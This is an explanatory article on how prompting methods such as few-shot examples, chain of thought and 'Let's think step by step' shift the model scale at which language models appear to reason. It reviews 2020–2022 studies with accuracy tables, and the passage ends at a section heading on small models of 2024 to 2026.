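# Prompt design and the scale at which language models appear able to reason

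## Prompting methods, model scale and the meaning of an emergence threshold

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and a prompt is the text it is given to continue. Prompt design is the choice of what to put in that text, such as a question alone, a question preceded by solved examples, or a question with an instruction to work in steps. Changing the prompt does not change the model, but it can raise the share of test questions the model answers correctly from under a fifth to most of them.

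Researchers also chart how scores rise as models grow. On many reasoning tests, small models score no better than chance, while large ones do well. The size at which scores rise sharply may not be the size at which models begin to reason, because each chart is made with a particular prompt. If a better prompt makes scores rise sharply at a smaller size, the smaller models may have had the ability all along. The prompt may also have contained part of the reasoning, or the models may already have been giving right answers in a form that the test could not count.

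### One word problem, four prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced its method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, leaving 9. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of asking questions like this one. The examples below apply each of them to the apple problem.

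| Method | What the prompt contains | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answer | The apple question, then "The answer is" | A number |
| Few-shot, direct answer | A solved question (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; answer 11), then the apple question | A number, in the same form as the example |
| Few-shot, chain of thought | The tennis question with its working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), then the apple question | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, then the answer |
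| Zero-shot, chain of thought | The apple question, then "Let's think step by step" | Steps in whatever form the model produces, then the answer |

A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples, and a few-shot prompt has a handful. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. In direct answering, the model gives only the final answer, whether or not the prompt has examples. In an illustration by Wei and colleagues, the prompt has one solved question about tennis balls, followed by a new question. The model gave the wrong answer, 27, when the example showed only its answer, and the right one, 9, when the example also showed the working. Most of the prompts in their experiments had eight examples.

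*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, largely established the current use of the labels "zero-shot" and "few-shot". Its few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Later models accept much longer prompts, which allows many-shot prompting, with dozens to thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues also warned that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form the answer should take. The problem is worse for a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, and may continue a question with another question.

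When a model is asked for steps without being shown examples, its final number can appear anywhere in the text. Kojima and colleagues therefore prompted twice. They let the model write its steps, then fed the whole text back with the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" at the end, and took the first number that followed. They tested a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Without examples or a request for steps, it scored 17.7%. Eight examples with direct answers raised the score only to 33.8%, while the instruction to think step by step, without examples, raised it to 78.7%. Eight examples with chains of thought raised it to 93.0%.

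This four-way comparison is harder to run with newer models. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI's o1, from 2024, received extra training on chains of thought. Such "reasoning models" work through steps before they respond, so asking one a bare question is still zero-shot prompting, but it no longer produces a direct answer.

### Parameters, training compute and pretraining loss

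Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count, N, is the simplest measure of its size. It ignores how much text the model learned from. Training compute, C, takes in both, since it counts the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that the training used:

C ≈ 6ND

where D is the number of training tokens. Brown and colleagues derive the 6 in two steps. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again, so the total comes to 6. The formula leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, because it usually accounts for less than 10% of the total.

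For a model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²² FLOPs

The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. It has 25 times as many parameters as the 7-billion model but used only about seven and a half times as much compute. A chart can therefore look quite different depending on whether its axis shows parameters or compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar training compute.

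Pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text, regardless of how much compute the training used. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%, on the right token, and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to nearly 14%.

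Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that loss is a better guide to a model's abilities than size. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got similar scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. On four datasets, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

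The result holds for one corpus, one way of cutting text into tokens and one architecture, so losses from different developers' data are hard to compare. In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on later tasks after a shift in the data. Du and colleagues also used only one type of prompt per dataset. For grade-school math problems, they used few-shot prompting with chains of thought, so their experiment doesn't show where performance would take off if the models answered directly.

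### What counts as emergent

In their paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Accuracy stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the climb by extrapolating from the smaller models. How sharp the climb looks depends partly on the scoring metric.

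The same paper includes the caveat that the scale at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", though later discussion often omits this. Better training data, a different architecture or a different training objective could lower that scale. For example, Google's PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks with 62 billion parameters, while two older models with 137 and 175 billion did not. The authors also list a better understanding of prompting among the ways to bring out abilities at a smaller scale. Their definition of emergence does not mention prompts, but their charts of tasks show how models perform when given a few examples (one, in the case of the largest test of word meaning), so each threshold they report is specific to a prompt as well as to a task.

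The apparent threshold also depends partly on chance, because a typical chart has only one training run per model size. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on synthetic tasks such as counting, changing only the random seed. Near the size where performance began to rise sharply, the runs split into a cluster that failed and a cluster that succeeded, so a single run could land in either. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size.

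### Task thresholds and technique thresholds

The word "threshold" has two meanings in this literature. A task threshold is the scale at which accuracy on a task first rises clearly above chance, under a stated prompt and scoring rule. A technique threshold is the scale above which a prompting technique beats the simpler prompt it replaces. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction between emergent prompted tasks and emergent prompting strategies.

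Chain-of-thought prompting is the standard example of a technique with its own threshold. In the early experiments, small models did worse with it than when they answered directly, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The invented figures below show how it can fail in small models and still lower the task threshold. Chance on this imaginary test is close to zero, and a score of 10% counts as clearly above chance.

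| Training compute (FLOPs) | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10²¹ | 2% | 1% |
| 5 × 10²¹ | 3% | 2% |
| 2 × 10²² | 4% | 10% |
| 8 × 10²² | 10% | 30% |
| 3.2 × 10²³ | 20% | 55% |

The technique threshold, where chain of thought overtakes direct answering, lies somewhere between 5 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Someone who tried chain of thought only on the two smallest models would conclude that it hurts performance. The task threshold is 8 × 10²² FLOPs with direct answers and 2 × 10²² with chain of thought, so testing only direct answers would overestimate the compute the ability needs by a factor of four.

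Real thresholds are seldom this precise. The paper on emergent abilities puts the point at which chain of thought overtakes direct answering on math word problems at about 10²³ FLOPs. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), which shares two authors with that paper, puts it at 10²². This tenfold difference is larger than many of the shifts that a change of prompt might cause. One of the model families behind these results, Google's LaMDA, has no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so a crossover in that range can't be located exactly.

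### Measuring a shift in compute

A chart of accuracy against compute shows the effect of a prompt in two ways. The vertical distance between the curves is the gain in accuracy at a fixed scale, which is 20 points for the model at 8 × 10²² FLOPs in the table. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, the horizontal distance shows the ratio between the amounts of compute at which the two prompts reach the same accuracy. Direct answering reaches 10% at 8 × 10²² FLOPs and chain of thought at 2 × 10²², a fourfold difference.

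Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the accuracy of a model with training compute C using the plain prompt, then the improved one. They then estimate the training compute C′ at which a model of the same family would match the improved score with the plain prompt. The gain is C′/C. For the table's model at 2 × 10²² FLOPs, C′ is 8 × 10²², so the gain is 4.

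The compute shift between two curves usually varies with the accuracy at which it is measured. At 20% accuracy, the table gives a different shift. Direct answering reaches that level at 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs and chain of thought at about 4 × 10²², halfway on the logarithmic scale between its compute values for 10% and 30%, so the ratio is 8. Below the technique threshold, the ratio drops under 1, which means the technique needs more compute than direct answering to reach the same accuracy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes the same point about improvements in training, where the size of the shift can vary because the old and new curves need not be parallel.

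The shift also depends on the task. Using published GPT-3 results, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain from few-shot prompting is more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, but about 2 on two other tests. The comparison also has to stay within one model family. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with the same compute as GPT-3, does far better on a broad exam, so comparing those two models would mix the effect of a prompt with the effect of years of better data and methods. If the plain prompt doesn't reach the improved score at any model size, there is no C′ to estimate.

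A fourfold shift in training compute does not reduce total compute fourfold, because writing out a chain of thought uses more computation per answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it uses up to ten times as much.

### Three readings of a gain

A shift measured this way shows how far a prompt moves a threshold, but not why. Brown and colleagues left that question open in 2020 by defining few-shot prompting to cover both a model that learns a task from the examples and one that recognizes a task it saw in training.

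On the most generous reading, the prompt exposes a latent ability that the trained weights already support but the plain prompt fails to bring out. The model could already subtract 20 from 23 and add 6, but answering directly left it no room to work through the steps in order. Kojima and colleagues lean this way, taking the success of one fixed sentence across many tasks as a hint of untapped abilities. If they are right, the old task threshold was too high, and other methods, such as light fine-tuning or drawing many answers from the model, should reveal the same ability without the special prompt.

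A prompt may instead supply part of the solution. The worked tennis example shows how to turn a story into two arithmetic steps, which is much of what the apple problem requires. The threshold would then be a property of the model and the prompt together, and corrupting the content of the examples should eliminate the gain. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction for further training, between increasing the probability of behaviors a model can already reach and adding new ones. A prompt does not change the weights, so anything it adds is available only while the prompt is in the context.

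The third possibility is that the prompt only changes the format of the answer. A scoring program that takes the first number it finds will mark "20 went to lunch, so 9" as wrong even if 9 is correct. For example, in Kojima and colleagues' results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, zero-shot prompting scored 12.7% with an answer prompt adapted to the expected format and 54.3% with the plain words "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure can hardly measure reasoning. The instruction to think step by step appears to add 42 points over that lower figure, but it reduces the score by 2 points when both conditions use the plain answer prompt.

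These explanations can all apply to the same test. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it, the instruction raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4% with the adapted answer prompt, and from 53.8% to 87.8% with the plain one. More than half of the apparent 78.6-point gain therefore disappears when the plain answer prompt is used. The remaining 34 points need another explanation, either an ability the model already had or a method the prompt supplied.

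## The first comparisons of prompts across model sizes, 2020 to 2022

The first large comparison of prompts across model sizes came with GPT-3 in 2020. Over the next two years, researchers made similar comparisons for prompts that ask for written steps. Their studies produced a rule of thumb that these prompts start to help at about 100 billion parameters, although their tables show gains in several smaller models.

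### GPT-3's zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot curves

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mix of text. They tested every model zero-shot, one-shot (with a single example) and few-shot. The eight models differ in little besides size, so their performance curves are easier to interpret than later comparisons between model families.

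Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models may be better at learning from the text in their prompts. On SuperGLUE, examples added 9.6 points for the smallest model and 15 for the largest, though the gain fluctuated at sizes in between. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) reports the same pattern in separately trained models. It also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. One of these, with 1.1 trillion parameters, gained 2.3 points from examples, less than the 3.6 points gained by an ordinary model with 6.7 billion parameters.

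The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy (%) on two-digit addition, where guessing scores close to zero, and on analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, where guessing scores 20%.

| Parameters | Addition, zero-shot | Addition, one-shot | Addition, few-shot | Analogies, zero-shot | Analogies, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
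| 350M | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 39.0 | 40.4 |
| 760M | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 45.2 | 42.8 |
| 1.3B | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 44.1 | 40.6 |
| 2.7B | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| 6.7B | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| 13B | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 |
| 175B | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 53.7 | 65.2 |

If 10% counts as clearly above chance, the task threshold for addition is 13 billion parameters without examples and 2.7 billion with one. All eight models were trained on the same number of tokens, so this is also a roughly fivefold shift in training compute. A single solved sum can't teach a model to add, only show what kind of question is coming and what the answer should look like. The 13-billion model's jump from 15% to 73% therefore seems to reflect an ability it already had, or answers that the zero-shot prompt failed to draw out in a usable form. At that size, the few-shot score was lower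 than the one-shot score.

On the analogies, examples raised the largest model's score by 11.5 points and changed the smaller models' scores by no more than about 5 points in either direction. Few-shot prompting thus had its own technique threshold on this task, as it did on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The LAMBADA examples used a fill-in-the-blank format to show that the answer was a single word. They raised the largest model's score from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 points. With only one example, the format did worse than the zero-shot prompt at every size.

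Even in 2020, no single explanation of what examples do fitted all the tasks. Results on a set of word puzzles suggest a different one, that the model learned the task from the prompt. In one puzzle, the model had to recover a word with random punctuation or spaces inserted between its letters. The largest model solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues argued that it seemed to learn the task from the prompt because such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, though they couldn't rule out that some did.

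### Scratchpads and the addition of long numbers

GPT-3 struggled to add numbers with more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to the model answering directly. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can't spend more computation on a hard problem before it starts to write the answer. Nye and colleagues let models write intermediate results first, in text they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and then the answer, 86.

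Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with up to eight digits. They trained one set of models on problems with scratchpads, which write out the intermediate steps, and another on problems with only the sums. Above a certain size, the scratchpad models could add, while the others failed even at 1 billion parameters. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in the fine-tuning data, the scratchpad models kept improving with size, while the direct-answer models failed completely. Wei and colleagues later reported, in their paper on emergent abilities, that the scratchpad begins to help with eight-digit addition at about 40 million parameters, or 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

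So writing out steps does not by itself require a huge model. But these models were trained on thousands of examples of one fixed procedure, which helps far more than a prompt with a handful of examples. Nye and colleagues also tested prompting, giving a 137-billion-parameter model four examples of evaluating polynomials. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% with direct answers to 20.1% with the scratchpad. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model went from 31.8% to 50.7%, so even its direct answers were more accurate than the much larger model's answers with prompted steps.

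When they asked the 137-billion-parameter model to trace short artificial Python programs from three examples, it scored near zero under the original scoring rule because it kept giving the final value the wrong variable name. Once they accepted that name, it scored 26.5%, compared with 11% for direct answers. On programs written by people, after fine-tuning on only 374 tasks, the model scored 5% with the scratchpad and 10% with direct answers. Scale was not enough to make the technique work when the programs were varied and there were few training examples.

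### Chain of thought on word problems

In 2022, Wei and colleagues put the written steps in the prompt, in ordinary language, instead of fine-tuning the model on them. They wrote eight solved problems by hand, without tuning them for performance, and used the same eight for four of their five sets of math word problems. For the fifth set, which was multiple-choice, they used four other examples. They compared these prompts with few-shot prompts whose examples gave only the answers.

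They ran both prompts on five sizes of Google's LaMDA, four of GPT-3, three of PaLM, and one each of UL2 and Codex. The table gives accuracy (%) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
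| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

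Every model below 10 billion parameters did worse when it wrote out reasoning steps. Wei and colleagues found that some outputs had fluent but illogical steps, while others were repetitive or never reached an answer that the scoring program could read. On StrategyQA, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored 20.6% with direct answers and 0.9% with steps. Both scores are far below what guessing would give, so they must mostly reflect missing or unreadable answers.

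Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps only once models reach around 100 billion parameters, but PaLM fits this poorly. With chain of thought, its 62-billion-parameter model tripled its score to 29.9% and beat the 540-billion-parameter model answering directly. The larger model took 8.6 times as much compute to train (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs against 2.9 × 10²³), according to the emergent-abilities paper by Wei and colleagues. The compute-equivalent gain from chain of thought must be larger than that, but it can't be calculated from these results because direct answering did not reach 29.9% at any size of PaLM.

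The crossover also depended on the difficulty of the problems and the model family. With worked steps in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 did slightly worse on problems that needed only one operation (88.8%, down from 90.9%), but it rose from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, whose problems need more than one. At 8 billion parameters, steps raised PaLM's score on MultiArith from 4.2% to 15.8% but lowered LaMDA's from 5.2% to 2.4%. That PaLM model, the smallest in its family, also gained 20 points on a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible.

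The smaller models failed partly because they made arithmetic errors. Wei and colleagues used a program to recalculate every equation in the written steps and carry the corrected results forward. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 scored 10.1% with direct answers and 12.5% with written steps. Correcting the arithmetic raised the score to 28.3%. UL2 had evidently set up many problems correctly but miscalculated the answers. On GSM8K, the correction raised its score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle on those harder problems.

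### Last letters and coin flips

Word problems mix language, arithmetic and planning, so Wei and colleagues used two toy tasks to isolate the ability to follow a procedure. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The other was the coin-flip task that Kojima and colleagues later reused.

When answering directly, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM got only 7.6% of two-word names right. With steps, it got almost all of them right, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM got about 85%, and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM got more than 18%. The 8-billion-parameter model with steps therefore outscored a model nearly 70 times its size that answered directly. Steps also raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA from 1.5% to more than 11%.

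This is the largest shift in any of the 2022 results, and the one to which the prompt contributes most. Wei and colleagues called these toy tasks because the examples already contain the full solution, which the model only has to repeat with new words. They took the failures of small models as a sign that the ability to perform abstract manipulations on unseen symbols appears at about 100 billion parameters. Their figures for the 8-billion-parameter models suggest that it begins at a smaller scale, with a low success rate.

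Longer names required the models to extend the procedure beyond anything in the prompt, because the examples still had two words while the test names had three or four. Models that answered directly scored zero. When they answered in steps, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM got 59.6% of three-word names and 13.4% of four-word names right, and the 540-billion-parameter model got 94.8% and 63.0%. Size made a much bigger difference here than it did on two-word names.

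On the coin task, where chance is 50%, the largest LaMDA scored 49.0% directly and 99.6% with steps. With steps, the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA reached only 55.5% and the 68-billion-parameter one 83.2%. The largest PaLM already solved the task without steps, so adding them could improve its score very little.

### What PaLM 540B got right that PaLM 62B did not

To see why size helped, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM had written with chain-of-thought prompting. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes, such as repetition or invented facts. The 540-billion-parameter model fixed a substantial portion of the errors in each group.

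One problem asked how many 6-inch pieces someone could cut from a 4-foot wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. In another problem, about a grocery bill with a delivery fee and a tip, the smaller model left out the tip but did everything else correctly.

The answers with a missing step were nearly correct, and a different prompt or a second attempt might have fixed some of them. The misunderstood questions look more like a limit of the smaller model itself. But the sample was small. Wei and colleagues also did not report how many problems the smaller model solved and the larger one missed, so the counts don't show how much the two models' abilities overlapped.

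### "Let's think step by step"

When a prompt includes worked examples, it is unclear how much of the model's method comes from the prompt. Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models with the instruction to think step by step and no examples. The table shows accuracy (%) on MultiArith for the original GPT-3 base models and two later versions of the largest one, both tuned by OpenAI to follow instructions.

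| Model | Zero-shot, direct | Few-shot, direct | Zero-shot, chain of thought | Few-shot, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.3B | 2.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Original, 1.3B | 1.3 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Original, 6.7B | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Original, 175B | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| Tuned, text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| Tuned, text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.8 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

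The instruction did almost nothing for the three smaller models, and five models from other families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, changed by less than 2 points. The instruction raised the 175-billion-parameter base model from 3.3% to 19.0%, so the effect doesn't depend on instruction tuning, though tuning greatly increases it. As far as outsiders could tell, the models in the last three rows are the same size, but their scores with the same instruction range from 19.0% to 78.7%, so parameter count alone would not explain the difference.

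On GSM8K, the instruction raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model's score from 7.0% to 10.5% and the 540-billion model's from 12.5% to 43.0%. With eight worked examples, they had scored 29.9% and 56.9%. Most of the 62-billion model's gain required the examples, while the 540-billion model got much of its gain from the one-sentence instruction alone. Either the examples gave the 62-billion model a method that it couldn't produce on its own, or they kept it working toward an answer in the right form. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, which is why later ablations of the examples matter.

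Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 wordings on text-davinci-002, again with MultiArith. A selection is below.

| Text placed before the model's answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "First," | 77.3 |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5 |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
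| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 |
| No added text | 17.7 |

Irrelevant sentences didn't help, so the gain did not come merely from more text in the prompt. "First," worked nearly as well as the best instruction, although it contains no method or advice about reasoning and only makes a list of steps the likely continuation. That is good evidence that this model could already solve many of the problems and that answering directly kept it from doing so. Accuracy still varied by 33 points among the wordings that invited steps. Kojima and colleagues ran this comparison only on their strongest model, so it doesn't show whether the best wording for a large model is also the best for a small one.

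They also checked the reasoning steps, which were correct in 94% of a sample of 50 correct answers produced with the instruction. In some of the wrong answers, the model reached the correct result but kept calculating, and such an answer is marked wrong when only the final number is scored. In a problem about a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and children eat free, the model correctly worked out that seven adults would pay $35, then added the eight children to the total and answered 43.

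### The thresholds listed in 2022

In the emergent-abilities paper, Wei and colleagues collected thresholds from many studies, including most of those above. The table below lists the thresholds for tasks first, then those for techniques.

| Task or technique | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | | | |
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
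| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Mapping concepts such as directions onto a text grid | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, on answering truthfully | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
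| Word in Context, on word meaning | PaLM | 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| **Techniques** | | | |
| Scratchpad for 8-digit addition (fine-tuning) | LaMDA | 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Checking facts against supplied text | Gopher | 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² |
| "Ask me anything" prompting | EleutherAI | 6B | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Differentiable search index, for finding documents | T5 | 11B | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Instruction following (fine-tuning) | FLAN | 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
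| Chain of thought, math word problems | LaMDA | 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Self-consistency, a vote among several chains of thought | LaMDA | 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Having a model judge whether its own answers are true | Anthropic | 52B | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought, StrategyQA | PaLM | 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought in several languages | PaLM | 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
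| Least-to-most prompting, from easier subproblems to harder ones | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Adding explanations to the examples | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |

The emergent-abilities paper's table lists 68 billion parameters for chain of thought on word problems, but the original chain-of-thought paper gives about 100 billion. The two papers share several authors and use the same LaMDA results, so the difference is probably due to rounding. The table refers to a specific model, the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, which is the smallest in its family that did better on GSM8K with steps than without (8.2% against 5.7%). "About 100 billion" is an order of magnitude for several model families. The text of the emergent-abilities paper also uses that figure for both chain of thought and instruction following, though its table lists 68 billion for each.

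The entries don't all represent the same degree of success. GPT-3's threshold for three-digit arithmetic is 13 billion parameters, yet Brown and colleagues found that their model of that size got fewer than 10% of such problems right, while the 175-billion model got at least 80%. Because chance is close to zero, a few correct answers are enough to count as emergence.

### Standard prompting as a lower bound

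Wei and colleagues concluded from their chain-of-thought results that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models." Where performance with direct answers stayed flat as model size increased, it often rose steeply when models were prompted to write out intermediate steps. Flat performance under standard prompting was therefore weak evidence that larger models had gained no ability. Wei and colleagues also asked which other prompts might extend the range of tasks that models could solve.

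The claim is a sound warning against treating a low score as proof of inability. It also applies to scores obtained with chain of thought, since small models often scored higher without it. But a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the true value is. On the letter task, the prompt contained the whole procedure, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do when given that procedure. The one-sentence instruction used by Kojima and colleagues provides better evidence of the model's own capability. Wei and colleagues left open whether the networks were "actually" reasoning.

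Scores near chance can hide progress in another way. Wei and colleagues examined six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the probability models gave to the correct answer improved with scale even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. Something relevant to the tasks was improving before accuracy did, but this measure couldn't predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply.

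The same paper's main evidence that thresholds can move also comes from BIG-Bench, where the 62-billion-parameter PaLM outperformed GPT-3 and LaMDA on 14 tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from more multilingual text and code, or from a design that splits numbers into separate digits. Nobody tested these explanations one at a time, because training that many large models would cost too much. The result is less striking when the models are compared by training compute, since PaLM has about a third of GPT-3's parameters but took almost as much compute to train, 2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs against 3.1 × 10²³. The 14 tasks show that models trained with similar amounts of compute can have different abilities, depending on how developers use that compute.

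### How precisely these studies could locate a threshold

Each model family had only three to five sizes, so LaMDA's gap between 8 and 68 billion parameters is not unusual. The crossover on GSM8K falls in a similar gap for PaLM, from 8 to 62 billion, and in a 26-fold gap for GPT-3, from 6.7 to 175 billion. If a prompt moved the crossover by a factor of five, such data might not show it. Brown and colleagues' series included a 13-billion-parameter model within the GPT-3 gap, but the later studies used the four sizes that OpenAI offered through its commercial interface. OpenAI had not confirmed those sizes, and Wei and colleagues wrote that the models "presumably" corresponded to them.

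Another flaw in the GSM8K table's GPT-3 series is that its three smaller models are from the 001 generation, while the largest is text-davinci-002, which had newer fine-tuning data. Kojima and colleagues tested both generations of the largest model on MultiArith with eight worked examples, and the older one scored 36.8% and the newer one 93.0%. Much of the apparent jump between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters may therefore come from the change in training.

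Differences between families are just as hard to attribute to size. With written steps, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% on GSM8K and the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 8.2%. This PaLM model had about twice the training compute, but LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter model reached only 14.3%, so extra size did not close the gap. The 100-billion-parameter figure is best taken as a description of a few model families from 2020 to 2022. Developers have since trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that benefit from written steps.

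## The same comparisons on small models of 2024 to 2026

Papers still quote the 2022 threshold of about 100 billion parameters, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) does in a footnote. But models with 2 billion parameters now solve most of the problems in GSM8K, where the largest PaLM reached 56.9% with worked examples. The model size at which chain of thought starts to help has evidently fallen, but it has also become harder to measure.

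Most small models released since 2024 write out steps unasked, so a bare question no longer tests how well they answer without steps. Recent studies mostly compare a bare question with an instruction to reason in steps, or compare that instruction with and without worked examples. The 2022 threshold instead came from comparing worked examples with examples that gave only the answers.

### A threshold near 1.6 billion parameters

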